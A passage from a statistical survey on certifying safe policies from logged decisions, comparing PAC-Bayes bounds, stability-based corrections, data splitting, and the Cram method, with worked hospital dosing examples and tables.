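This extends the unequal division of δ. If Q puts all its probability on one rule with prior weight p, the divergence is ln(1/p), the same penalty as before. If Q instead spreads its probability equally over 1,000 rules from a million equally weighted ones, the penalty drops from ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 to ln(1,000) = 6.9. The penalty can therefore be smaller when many similar rules all do well, because Q can spread its probability over them.

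In an infinite class, a single rule usually has zero prior weight, so choosing it alone would make the divergence infinite. Practical methods instead add normally distributed noise to the rule's parameters. If P and Q have the same noise level, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Moving 20 parameters by one standard deviation each gives a divergence of 10, and moving 10,000 parameters by about 0.045 each gives roughly the same value. The divergence therefore depends on how far the search moves from the prior's center rather than on how many parameters the policy has.

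Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, give a bound of this type for one-step decisions. With costs from 0 to 1, it can be written in two steps:

A = (1/n) · Σᵢ π_Q(aᵢ|sᵢ) · ln(1 + λ(1 − Cᵢ) / b(aᵢ|sᵢ)) − [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / n

U(π_Q) = 1 − (e^A − 1)/λ

The analyst fixes λ > 0 in advance. The logarithm limits the influence of logs with rare actions, and a larger λ limits it more. With probability at least 1 − δ, U(π_Q) is at least the true expected cost of π_Q for every distribution Q at once.

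The proof starts with a single rule θ with expected return V(θ). Let Xᵢ be its weighted return on log i. The mean of 1 + λXᵢ over possible logs is 1 + λV(θ), so the ratio (1 + λXᵢ)/(1 + λV(θ)) has mean 1. The logs are independent, so the product of these ratios over all n logs, Z(θ), also has mean 1. Averaging Z(θ) over the prior on rules gives a single random number that is never negative and has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.

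When the average of Z(θ) over P doesn't exceed 1/δ, the bound holds for every rule. A rule with prior weight p has Z(θ) ≤ 1/(pδ), since otherwise that rule alone would push the average above 1/δ. For a general Q, by a standard inequality, the average of ln Z(θ) over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), and rearranging this gives the bound. If P depended on the logs, the average of Z(θ) over P might not have expectation 1, and the proof would fail.

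Suppose the hospital with 10,000 logs and two equally common doses finds a policy that almost always makes the same choice for a given patient and has a true complication rate of 10%. Let δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.05. If the logs turn out exactly as expected, the bound is 0.130 when KL = 0 (the policy was fixed in advance), 0.151 when KL = 10, and 0.337 when KL = 100. With a limit of 0.2 on the complication rate, the hospital could certify the policy in the first two cases but not the third.

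The certificate applies only to the randomized policy, under which two identical patients might get different doses. Some of the rules in Q may exceed the cost limit even though their average does not. If the hospital drew one rule and used it for everyone, or removed the noise, the bound would not cover the resulting policy.

### From training objectives to certificates

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, applied PAC-Bayes to this problem. They used the behavior policy as the prior, which is allowed because it was fixed before it produced the logs. One version of their bound holds for every truncation level at once, so the analyst can choose the level using the same logs. This version has a larger penalty for levels that allow larger weights.

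However, the margin grows quickly when the behavior policy took some actions rarely. In the hospital example with KL = 10, London and Sandler's bound is 0.208, which just misses the limit, while the logarithmic bound meets it. With ten equally likely treatments instead of two, their bound would be 0.78 and the logarithmic one 0.28. In practice, London and Sandler turned the divergence into a penalty of tuned strength on the distance between the new and old policies' parameters. Their bound, like the 2015 one, served as a training objective.

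Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin tested whether such bounds could certify an improvement in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022). They turned four sets of labeled images and video into logged decisions by letting an old policy pick a label and recording only whether it was right. They searched for the policy with the lowest upper bound on cost and counted a success if that bound was below the old policy's cost. At δ = 0.05, London and Sandler's bound never succeeded, and on some data sets it was vacuous, meaning no lower than the worst possible cost.

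Two new bounds did much better. One succeeded in most settings but sometimes failed when the old policy strongly favored particular actions. The other accounts for the variance of the weights and subtracts a constant from the costs to reduce noise. With that constant set at the middle of the cost range, it certified an improvement in every setting. The comparison used the old policy's true cost, which a hospital would have to estimate, so a real certificate would also need a margin for the error in that estimate.

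Logarithmic smoothing tightened the guarantees further. Across 200 scenarios, the certified improvement averaged 26% of the gap between the old policy and a perfect one, while the actual improvement averaged 37%. The average certified improvement was therefore about 70% of the average actual improvement, but these averages do not show how often the certified improvement was positive. For a policy fixed in advance, on a data set of chess endgames, the logarithmic smoothing bound was 36% away from the true value with 256 logs and 3.5% away with 16,384. A variance-based bound with capped weights was 92% and 14% away, respectively.

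In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) also learned randomized neural network policies with non-vacuous guarantees. A non-vacuous guarantee is weaker than a certificate, since the bound can still be far above the cost limit.

Later work has mostly made these bounds more widely usable. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) extends the logarithmic bound to logs from a series of policies, each trained on the data from all the earlier ones. On images of handwritten digits, collecting the same number of logs in ten rounds instead of one raised the final policy's average reward from 0.67 to 0.78. These are actual rewards, not certified ones, so the result is evidence that the bound is a good training objective. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) removes the need to fix a parameter such as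 λ in advance.

*PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (Ishikawa and Tamano, 2026) accounts for recorded outcomes that may make a treatment look better than it is. The user supplies a limit on how much each record might overstate the true benefit, and the method subtracts it before calculating the bound. The bound covers both the treatment rule and the model that predicts outcomes, so an analyst can fit both on all the data. The gains the paper reports are in the quality of the learned treatment rules, so they too support the bound mainly as a training objective.

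### Paying for policies nobody would choose

One objection is that most policies in a large class are bad, and the search would never return them. *SNPL* argues that correcting over the whole class weakens the guarantee because it covers policies that the algorithm does not select. In the finite example, the hospital must correct for a million dosing rules even if the logs rule out all but a hundred. It cannot reduce K to 100 afterward, because it used the same logs to choose those hundred.

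A bound that depends on the variance at least keeps the policies that are hardest to measure from widening the margin for the others. Suppose the doctors gave one dose to 90% of patients and the other to 10%, and the remaining numbers are as before, with KL = 10. Ishikawa and Tamano's margin depends on the rarest treatment, so it is 0.48 for every policy, even with the best choice of its tuning parameter. The logarithmic bound is 0.03 above the true cost for a policy that always gives the common dose and 0.18 above it for one that always gives the rare dose.

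The prior reduces the penalty for the size of the class. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out that a covering number is the same for every policy in a class, while the KL divergence depends on the policy that the search returns. With the behavior policy as the prior, the penalty for a modest change to current practice is small, however many radical alternatives the class contains.

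This answer works only if a good policy lies near the prior. A hospital whose current practice is poor may need a large change, which would make the bound much looser. It could learn a better prior from some of the logs and calculate the bound on the others, but then it would be splitting the data again. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin did something similar when they trained the old policy, and hence the center of the prior, on 5% of the data and used the rest for the logs. If the hospital deployed the learned prior itself, the divergence would be zero, and the procedure would be a held-out test of one candidate. PAC-Bayes also allows intermediate choices, where the hospital uses part of the data to find a promising region and the rest to both refine and certify the policy.

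### Single decisions and long episodes

Nearly all of these results concern one decision per log, such as which dose to give or which advertisement to show. The logarithmic bound extends to longer episodes if each episode counts as one log and the policy draws a rule once per episode. But b(aᵢ|sᵢ) then becomes a product over all the steps, which has the problems described earlier.

The earlier example had a deterministic policy and 20 choices between two equally likely actions. If the true cost is 0.1 and KL = 10, getting the bound within 0.1 of that cost would take about 2.5 billion episodes. Even a policy fixed in advance would need more than half a billion. The main obstacle is therefore importance weighting rather than the penalty for searching, and a held-out test faces the same obstacle.

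The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PAC-Bayes as less developed for sequential problems than other approaches. Most results either require independent episodes or can become loose when episodes are long. For some earlier bounds, the amount of data needed grew with the fourth power of the effective episode length. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to the first power and obtained non-vacuous guarantees for simulated walking robots.

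Zitouni and colleagues calculated each bound from new episodes collected with the center of the current policy distribution, so the weights only had to correct for small differences between policies. Their experiments therefore do not show that a hospital could certify a very different policy from old records. The theorem also assumes that the weighted rewards stay within the range of ordinary rewards. In practice this means capping large weights, which would make the bound very conservative for a policy far from the one that produced the logs. The margin also depends on how long the starting state continues to affect the system, which they had to estimate. If that estimate is too low, the margin can be too small for the stated confidence level.

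## The case for adding noise to the search instead of splitting the logs

If a hospital picks one dosing rule at random from a million candidates, it can test that rule on all its logs at the full δ, because the choice didn't depend on the logs. If it instead picks the rule that performs best on those logs, the choice depends on every log and the test is biased in the rule's favor. Adding random noise to the estimates during the search limits how much any single log can influence the choice, and testing at a smaller δ can make up for the influence that remains. The hospital can then use all its logs for both the search and the test.

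### Measuring how much a search depends on each log

A search is ε-stable if, for any two sets of n logs D and D′ that differ in only one log, and any set E of possible choices,

P(choice from D is in E) ≤ e^ε · P(choice from D′ is in E).

These probabilities come only from the search's random numbers. With ε = 0.001, replacing one patient's log changes the probability of any choice by at most about a thousandth of its value. Computer scientists introduced the same condition in 2006 as differential privacy, a way to publish statistics without revealing any one person's data.

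A search that always picks the lowest estimate is not ε-stable for any ε. When two policies are nearly tied, one log can change the probability of picking the first from 0 to 1.

Consider again the hospital with 10,000 logs, two equally common doses and costs between 0 and 1. It picks rule A over rule B with probability

1 / (1 + e^x), where x = 2.5 · (Ĵ(A) − Ĵ(B)).

A log's weight is at most 2, so replacing one log changes the difference between the two estimates by at most 4/10,000 = 0.0004. This changes x by at most 0.001, so the search is 0.001-stable. But the search is now very weak. Even when A's estimated cost is 0.1 lower than B's, a very large difference with this many logs, the hospital picks A only 56% of the time.

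### From stability to a corrected error rate

Replacing all 10,000 logs could multiply the probability of a choice by up to e^(0.001 × 10,000), or about 22,000. Dividing δ by that number would leave too small an error allowance for a useful test. But some logs make a given choice more likely and others make it less likely, so if the logs are independent, their effects mostly cancel. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use this cancellation to derive a much smaller bound in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

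For a possible choice y, let P(y|D) be the probability that the search picks y from logs D, and let P(y) be the average of this probability over all the sets of logs the behavior policy might have produced. The proof concerns g(D) = ln[P(y|D)/P(y)].

- The average of g is at most zero, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average.
- Replacing one log changes g by at most ε.
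- McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a function of many independent inputs can stray from its average when no single input matters much. Here it gives P(g(D) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(nε²)).
- By Bayes' rule, e^g(D) is also the factor by which the logs D become likelier once we know that the search picked y. Since g is rarely large, the choice says little about which logs the hospital has.

It follows that for any δ′ between 0 and δ,

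P(false certificate) ≤ e^k · P(false certificate on fresh logs) + δ′, where k = nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/δ′)/2).

A test at level α′ gives a false certificate on fresh logs with probability at most α′. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for α′ gives the corrected level:

α′ = (δ − δ′) · exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/δ′)/2))

Dwork and colleagues call a limit like k a bound on max-information. In *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016), Rogers, Roth and colleagues worked out the correction for hypothesis tests in general and extended it to a looser form of differential privacy that permits normally distributed noise.

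Let δ = 0.1, δ′ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1/√n. The terms in the exponent are 0.005 and 0.163, so α′ = 0.09 × e^(−0.168) ≈ 0.076. The analyst can choose any δ′ before seeing the logs, and the best value here is about 0.0013, which raises α′ to 0.081. α′ does not depend on the number of logs, n, because ε is proportional to 1/√n.

The table applies the formula to the two dosing rules at δ = 0.1, using the best δ′ in each row. The second column gives the chance of picking the rule whose estimated cost is 0.1 lower.

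| ε√n | Chance of picking the better-looking rule | Corrected level α′ | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.081 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.035 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.011 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.0005 | 3.28 |

With only two rules, the union bound is clearly better. Its critical value is 1.645, and the hospital can always take the better-looking rule if it passes. But the union bound gets stricter as the class grows, while the stability correction stays the same. The union bound would reach the critical values of 2.30 and 3.28 at about nine and 190 policies, respectively. The case for adding noise therefore depends on a large class and a search that still works well despite the noise.

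### The reusable holdout

This use of differential privacy began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), in which Dwork's group studied analysts who ask a long series of questions about one data set, each depending on earlier answers. Their 2015 paper extended the idea to any kind of analysis and proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst reuse held-out data many times.

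The analyst can do anything with the training data but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, Thresholdout compares the training average with the held-out average. If the gap is below a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

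To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They split the records evenly between training and held-out data, kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on an ordinary held-out test was above 63%. Thresholdout's estimates stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%. When 20 of the attributes did carry some information about the labels, an analyst using Thresholdout could still find a good classifier.

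However, the experiment used less noise than the proof requires. By the theorem, answering 100 questions to within 0.04 with 95% confidence would take about 8.6 million held-out records, even with a budget of one. A hospital could turn such an answer into a certificate by adding 0.04 to a policy's estimated cost, but few hospitals have that many records.

Limiting what the analyst learns can also work without noise. Suppose an analyst tests dosing rules one at a time, learns only whether each one passes, and stops at the first pass. Every result before she stops is a failure, so the search data alone determine which rule she would try next. Dividing δ by the largest number of rules she might try is therefore enough to account for the multiple tests. The eleventh dosing rule described earlier was different because the analyst had studied the test patients before designing it.

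Also in 2015, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues tightened the link between stability and accuracy and extended it to more kinds of questions. *SNPL* cites their work for its correction, although Dwork and colleagues prove the same formula.

### Safe noisy policy learning

Safe noisy policy learning (SNPL) is a method for choosing among a large but finite set of policies. It separates the goal outcome, which the policy should improve, from guardrail outcomes, which it must not make much worse. In the main example, a technology company decides which users should get text messages. The goal is to retain more users, and one guardrail is the cost of the messages, which may rise by at most 50% over the existing policy. Retention is also a guardrail, so that a certified policy cannot reduce it.

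For each policy and guardrail, the method calculates a confidence bound and measures how far it lies inside the limit. The smallest of these distances is the policy's headroom, which is negative if any bound breaks its limit. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose ε and the maximum length of the shortlist, η, and calculate α′.
2. Draw a random threshold centered on zero.
3. Go through the policies in order. For each one, calculate its headroom on all the logs, add fresh noise, and put the policy on the shortlist if the result is above the threshold. Stop when the shortlist holds η policies.
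4. Recalculate the shortlisted policies' bounds on all the logs without noise, at level α′ and with a correction for testing several policies. One version uses the union bound and another uses a sup-t band.
5. Among the policies that meet every limit, return the one with the best estimated goal outcome. If none does, keep the existing policy.

The result is a certificate for one policy that the company can deploy. Only the shortlist has to be stable. The last step can use exact estimates because the corrected bounds hold for every policy on the shortlist at once.

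The method also divides the error rate among the guardrails, which is unnecessary for a certificate. Every policy on the shortlist has to meet all its limits, so the earlier argument about several limits applies to each one.

### How much noise stability requires

The noise has to hide the effect of any one log. Let B be the largest change in a policy's headroom that replacing one log can cause. The method draws its noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is 2Bη/ε for the threshold and 4Bη/ε for each policy.

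B is finite only if outcomes are bounded and the behavior policy gave every action at least some known minimum probability, c. Otherwise one log could have an unlimited effect. Under these conditions, B shrinks like 1/n. With ε proportional to 1/√n, the noise shrinks like 1/√n, so with enough logs the shortlist will consist mostly of policies that meet the limits.

Even thousands of logs may not be enough to make the noise small. In the text-message experiment, c = 0.5, η = 10 and ε = 0.1/√n. With 12,000 logs, the formulas give noise with an average size of at least 15 for the threshold and 29 for each policy, although the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. A policy with 0.2 more headroom than another would be less than 1% more likely to get onto the shortlist. The algorithm would usually fill the list from the first few dozen of its 2,949 policies, almost regardless of how good they were. *SNPL*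 describes the shortlist as a random subset when comparing the method with a correction over the whole class.

A random shortlist can still be useful if many policies in the class meet the limits, because testing ten policies requires a much smaller correction than testing thousands. But a company could draw ten policies at random without looking at the logs and test them at the full δ, with no stability correction. The noisy search is worth that correction only if the noise is small enough for the logs to guide the search. With the experiment's settings, reducing the noise on each policy to an average of 0.1 would take at least a billion logs. Shortlisting a single policy and raising ε to 0.5/√n would reduce this to about 410,000 logs, but α′ would fall to 0.035.

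The method suits single decisions, because long episodes make the problem much worse. In a long episode, c becomes the probability of a whole sequence of actions. In the earlier example of 20 choices between two equally likely actions, the noise would be about 500,000 times larger, and the hospital would need nearly 300 billion times as many logs to offset it.

The policies also have to come from outside the data the method uses. The company built its 2,949 policies from most of a data set of 1.2 million observations and kept about 13,000 observations for the method, so it had already split its data once.

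The argument for the version with sup-t bands also has a gap. This version combines importance weights with predicted outcomes, and its formula for B includes only the replaced log's own contribution to the estimate. But that log is also used to fit the model that predicts outcomes, so replacing it can change the predictions for other users. Fitting the model on separate data would solve this but would require another split.

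Averaging can make a search more stable without adding noise. *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) proposes policy-vote bagging, which learns a policy from each of many random subsamples and chooses actions by their vote. If each subsample contains a tenth of the patients, replacing one patient affects only about a tenth of the votes. Smaller subsamples make the result more stable but each policy less accurate. This stability limits how much a policy's true performance varies from one data set to another, which lowers the risk of learning a poor policy. It does not limit changes in the probability of each choice, so it does not justify using α′ in a test on the same logs.

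### Dividing the information in each log

An analyst can divide the information in every log between the search and the test, instead of assigning whole logs to one or the other. The simplest version, called thinning, assumes that each policy's estimated cost Ĵ has a normally distributed error with a known standard error s. The analyst draws a normal random number Z with mean zero and standard deviation s, searches using Ĵ + 2Z, and tests using Ĵ − Z/2. The errors of these two numbers are independent because Ĵ contributes s² to their covariance and Z contributes −s². The analyst can therefore choose a policy using the first number and run an ordinary test on it at the full δ using the second.

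Thinning gives a certificate for one policy, but it creates no extra information. The variance is 5s² in the search and 1.25s² in the test, the same as when a fifth of the logs go to the search and the rest to the test. The advantage of thinning is that every patient contributes to both, which helps if a few patients have a rare disease and a random split might put them all in the search or all in the test. With many policies, the noise must have the same correlations as the estimates. The method assumes that the errors are normal and the correlations are known. Both assumptions are approximations, and they are least reliable when a few logs have very large weights.

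Data carving recovers information that a normal split throws away. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) points out that a held-out test ignores all the search data, although it only needs to correct for the choice they led to. Carving searches one part of the logs and then tests on all of them, comparing the result only with data sets that would have led to the same choice. If a dosing rule won the search by a wide margin, nearly any data set would have led to the same choice, so the search logs still provide almost all their evidence about the rule's cost, but they provide much less if it barely won.

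An analyst can also certify a single deployable policy by adjusting the test for how the policy was chosen, but it is hard to work out which data sets would have led to the same choice. Statisticians have formulas for some simple selection rules, but not for a search that trains a neural network. The analyst might have to repeat such a search thousands of times on simulated data.

Methods like these may also give tighter bounds after a noisy search than the stability correction does. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) criticize corrections, including the stability correction, that start from the ordinary estimate, which selection has biased, and widen the interval until it is valid. In one comparison, they simulated varying numbers of normally distributed measurements, added Laplace noise, picked the largest result, and calculated a 95% interval for its true mean.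 For the same noisy choice, an interval based on the information the noisy values had not revealed was much narrower than the stability interval at every sample size and noise level they tried. With 100 measurements, it was even narrower on average than the best possible interval centered on the biased estimate. These are two-sided intervals for independent measurements with known variance, so the advantage may differ for a certificate's one-sided bounds and correlated policies.

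Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, argue against selecting hypotheses first and testing them afterward. They prove that for any such procedure, some method defined directly on the full set of hypotheses is at least as powerful. This holds even for data splitting, where the full set may be infinite. For a hospital, a well-designed test covering every dosing rule could therefore do at least as well as a split or carving. The union bound is only one such test and is often too conservative, so the result doesn't guarantee that it would do as well.

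### The Cram method

Jia, Imai and Li (2024), in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, alternate between learning and testing, like students in a cram school who take practice tests. With the logs in 20 random batches, the procedure is:

1. Start with the existing policy, π₀. Learn π₁ from batch 1, and use batches 2 to 20 to estimate how much the cost changes from π₀ to π₁.
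2. Learn π₂ from batches 1 and 2, and use batches 3 to 20 to estimate the change from π₁ to π₂.
3. Continue in the same way until π₁₉, which the last batch compares with π₁₈. Then learn the final policy, π₂₀, from all the logs.
4. Add up the 19 estimated changes to estimate how the final policy's cost differs from the existing policy's.

Each comparison uses only logs that neither policy was trained on. The policy changes most early in the process, when nearly all the logs are available to measure the changes. Later, fewer logs remain for testing, but the changes are also smaller.

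This works only if the average change in the policy's treatment probabilities eventually shrinks faster than 1/t, where t is the number of batches used so far. Jia and colleagues enforce this for any learning method by mixing each new policy with the previous one and giving the new one less and less weight. They recommend letting the method learn normally for at least the first 80% of the data.

In 77 simulated settings, the Cram method produced better policies than learning from 80% of the data and testing on 20%, and its standard errors were more than 40% smaller, about the gain from tripling the test data. It would reduce the standard error much less compared with the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, which already tests on 80% of the logs. Even if the policy stopped changing after the first of the 20 batches, the Cram method would test on 95% of the logs, which would make the standard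 error only 8% smaller. Its main benefit over that algorithm would be learning the policy from all the logs instead of a fifth of them.

No logs are left to evaluate the change from π₁₉ to π₂₀. In the simulations this made the estimated improvement slightly too small, because the last update usually helped. If the last update raised the cost, the estimate would be too favorable. A hospital that wants a certificate can deploy π₁₉ instead, because the procedure has evaluated every step leading to it.

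The Cram method gives a confidence interval for the particular policy it learned, so a hospital can deploy that policy if its one-sided upper bound is below the cost limit and otherwise keep the existing one. With many logs, the chance of a false certificate is then at most about δ. This rule addresses the objection in *SNPL* that the method gives an interval for only a single outcome and does not ensure that the policy meets any limit. If there are several limits, the hospital should divide δ among them, because the same logs affect both the bounds and which limits the policy breaks.

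The guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the number of batches grows. It covers single decisions with known treatment probabilities. The intervals were still accurate in simulations with 1,000 observations. The proof also requires the learned policy to converge to one that differs from the existing policy. If no policy improves on current practice and the search keeps returning to it, the estimated changes shrink toward zero and the normal approximation may fail.

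## Which approach certifies more policies from the same logs

All the approaches described so far can keep the rate of false certificates near δ, but they differ in how many good policies they fail to certify, or in how many logs they need before a good policy usually passes. In the 2017 version of the insulin simulation, an algorithm with no safety test stopped making hypoglycemia worse slightly before the algorithm with the test began to certify policies regularly, at roughly 100 to 150 days of data. Thomas and colleagues attribute this lag to requiring a guarantee. The lag was short in their simulation, but it can be much longer when improvements are small compared with the noise.

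### The price of one test

Suppose a policy's true cost is g below the limit and the weighted costs have a standard deviation of σ. The number of test logs that gives the policy a chance p of passing is

n = (z_δ + z_p)² · σ² / g²

Here z_δ is the test's critical value and z_p is the extra margin, in standard errors, needed to pass with probability p (0.842 for an 80% chance). With σ = 0.5, g = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a single test needs (1.645 + 0.842)² × 100, or about 620 logs. A union bound over 100 policies raises the critical value to 3.291 and the requirement to about 1,710 logs.

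A policy's distance from the limit often affects the number of logs needed more than the number of policies does. A single test of a policy only 0.025 under the limit would need about 2,470 logs, more than a test corrected for 100 policies needs when the policy is 0.05 under. The importance weights can have an even larger effect. In the earlier example of 20 choices between two equally likely actions, even a policy fixed in advance needed more than half a billion logs.

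An analyst cannot avoid the correction by setting a more lenient passing mark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on the same benchmark. It proves that if N unrelated changes are all worthless, a mark well below √(2 ln N) standard errors will almost certainly let at least one through when N is large. For 100 changes, √(2 ln N) is 3.03, not far below the union bound's 3.291. A smaller correction therefore has to rely on something else, such as the similarity of the candidates or an order chosen in advance.

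### What a split costs

Holding back test logs avoids the correction but leaves fewer logs for computing the bound. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of logs, so using only 80% of them for the test makes the margin 1/√0.8 ≈ 1.12 times as wide. The last column of the table shows how many policies a union bound on all the logs could cover with the same margin at δ = 0.05.

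| Share of logs kept for the test | Extra width | Policies a union bound could cover at that width |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 29% | 3 |
| 50% | 41% | 5 |
| 25% | 100% | 100 |

By this measure, an even split is better than a union bound for any class of more than five policies. But the table leaves out the search, which also has fewer logs. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) separates the possible gain lost because the candidate list lacks the best policy from the gain lost because the final choice misses the best safe policy on the list.

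The loss in the search can be the larger one. If the search uses one fifth of the logs, a test with 620 logs requires 775 in all, less than half of the 1,710 that the union bound needs for 100 policies. But the search then has only 155 logs, so the good policy's advantage of 0.05 is 1.25 standard errors. If the other 99 policies are unrelated and at the limit, one of them will probably look better by luck. The search then picks the good policy only 12% of the time, and the hospital certifies it about 10% of the time. Using the union bound on the same 775 logs, the hospital would certify it 31% of the time.

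The result reverses if the policies are nearly identical. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 dosing rules whose estimates rise and fall together, and all of them are three standard errors below the limit when measured on all the logs, so it doesn't matter which one the search picks. The 2015 split certifies a rule 85% of the time, and the union bound only 19% of the time. A sup-t band, which accounts for the correlation between the estimates, would certify one about 91% of the time.

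A union bound thus needs more data when there are more policies, while a split needs more data when good policies are harder to tell from bad ones. For a very large number of unrelated hypotheses, *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) compares a union bound on all the data with a procedure that screens hypotheses on one part and tests the survivors on the other. Even when the split keeps the best number of hypotheses, it can only match the smallest effect that the union bound reliably detects. If the data is divided evenly, the split has to test about √m of the m hypotheses to match the union bound. If it tests only one, the effect has to be about 1.4 times as large, so detecting the same effect takes twice as many logs.

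### A comparison on real and simulated data

*SNPL* compares these approaches most directly. Its noisy method uses all the logs to shortlist policies, then tests the shortlist on the same logs at a stricter level. The paper compares this method with a union bound over the whole class and with three data splits, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the logs to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. Each method ran 300 times with δ set to 0.1.

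The text-message experiment used 2,949 policies and data sets of different sizes, drawn with replacement from about 13,000 observations. With 12,000 observations and exact bounds, the noisy method certified a new policy 99.3% of the time, while no rival did so more than 34% of the time. Its average gain in user retention was 2.5 times that of the best rival. With 8,000 observations, it certified a new policy about four times as often as the best rival.

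The advantage was smaller with approximate bounds. At 1,000 observations, the noisy method's pass rate was about 0.3 higher than the best rival's, a 50% relative increase. At 4,000, the noisy method still had the highest pass rate, but the union bound produced a larger average gain. The union bound's margins were by then narrow enough for many policies to pass, and it could select the best of them from the whole class instead of from a shortlist of ten.

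The width of the bounds explains only part of the noisy method's success. According to the formula for the exact bounds, the main part of the union bound's margin was 39% wider than the noisy method's. But the split that searched 25% of the logs had a margin about 12% narrower than the noisy method's, and it still passed at most 34% of the time. A more likely explanation is that the split could test only one policy, chosen for its high estimated retention, while the noisy method tested ten and needed only one to pass.

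As the previous section showed, the noise in this experiment was so large that the shortlist was close to a random draw. The comparison did not include a truly random shortlist, which would need no stability correction, or a data split that tests several candidates. The comparison is therefore good evidence for testing a shortlist when many policies meet the limits, but weak evidence for using the noisy search to choose the shortlist.

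The second experiment used approximate bounds and simulated data with stronger signals. Each data set had 1,000 observations, and a new policy had to improve one outcome while keeping at least 90% of another. The table gives the share of runs that certified a new policy, followed by the average gain.

| Method | 500 policies | 1,000 policies | 2,500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% searched | 47%, 0.046 | 51%, 0.049 | 51%, 0.051 |
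| Split, 50% searched | 40%, 0.038 | 38%, 0.037 | 40%, 0.040 |
| Split, 75% searched | 21%, 0.017 | 22%, 0.021 | 21%, 0.018 |
| Union bound, all logs | 63%, 0.050 | 54%, 0.043 | 54%, 0.036 |
| Noisy method | 19%, 0.021 | 23%, 0.026 | 20%, 0.024 |

The noisy method did clearly worse than both the union bound and the split that searched 25%. With 2,500 policies, the union bound passed about as often as that split, perhaps slightly more often, but gained 30% less. The treatment in this simulation harms the outcome to be improved and helps the other one, so the largest gains come from treating almost nobody, which leaves the other outcome only slightly above the 90% limit. Wide margins rule out such policies and leave safer ones that gain less. With 500 policies the margins were narrower, and the union bound had the highest pass rate and about the same gain as the best split.

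If runs that kept the old policy count as zero gain, the noisy method gained about 0.12 each time it passed, close to the maximum of 0.125, which comes from treating nobody. The order of the list may explain this, because with so much noise the method fills its shortlist starting with the first policies on the list. If the list started with the lowest cutoffs, those policies would treat almost nobody. Shuffling the list would show how much the results of either experiment depend on its order.

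None of the methods certified a bad policy in the simulated experiment. On the message data, the noisy method and the union bound made no errors either, but the approximate splits did when data were scarce. The worst error rate was 0.44, for the split that used 75% of at most 500 observations for the search, which left at most 125 for the test. This rate is the share of bad policies among runs that certified a new policy, whereas δ limits the share among all runs. The split was still within the 10% limit if it certified a new policy in fewer than 23% of runs. Above 500 observations, the splits' error rates were below 0.1 even among runs that certified a new policy.

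### How many logs to search

The 2015 algorithm uses one fifth of the logs to search for a candidate policy, which is a rule of thumb. UMass' *Safety Test* tutorial uses 40% in its code, but calls this choice arbitrary and the best split an open question. A later tutorial from Seldonian ML also uses 40%. Cho and colleagues leave the ratio to the user.

No single split ratio suits every problem, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are ten unrelated dosing rules, and the only good one is four standard errors below the limit when measured on all the logs. The table gives the chance of certifying the good rule at δ = 0.05 when the other nine are at the limit and when they are four standard errors above it.

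| Share of logs searched | Others right at the limit | Others far over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 94% |
| 40% | 76% | 93% |
| 50% | 77% | 88% |
| 60% | 74% | 81% |
| No split, union bound | 92% | 92% |

A small search set is enough when the bad policies are easy to recognize, and the remaining logs are more useful in the test. When the bad policies are hard to recognize, using only a fifth of the logs for the search certifies far fewer policies than the best split. Using 40% comes close to the best result in both cases, so the tutorial's arbitrary choice is reasonable here. The union bound does well in both cases because ten policies need only a small correction.

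Research on related problems also finds that the best ratio varies. In *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026), the chance of detecting a real effect changed considerably with the share of data used for planning, though a range of shares came close to the best. The optimized split generally detected real effects more often than a union bound or a naive split, but it only roughly matched the union bound when the test made no allowance for hidden bias. These results use the best ratio for each simulated setting, which an analyst would not know in advance.

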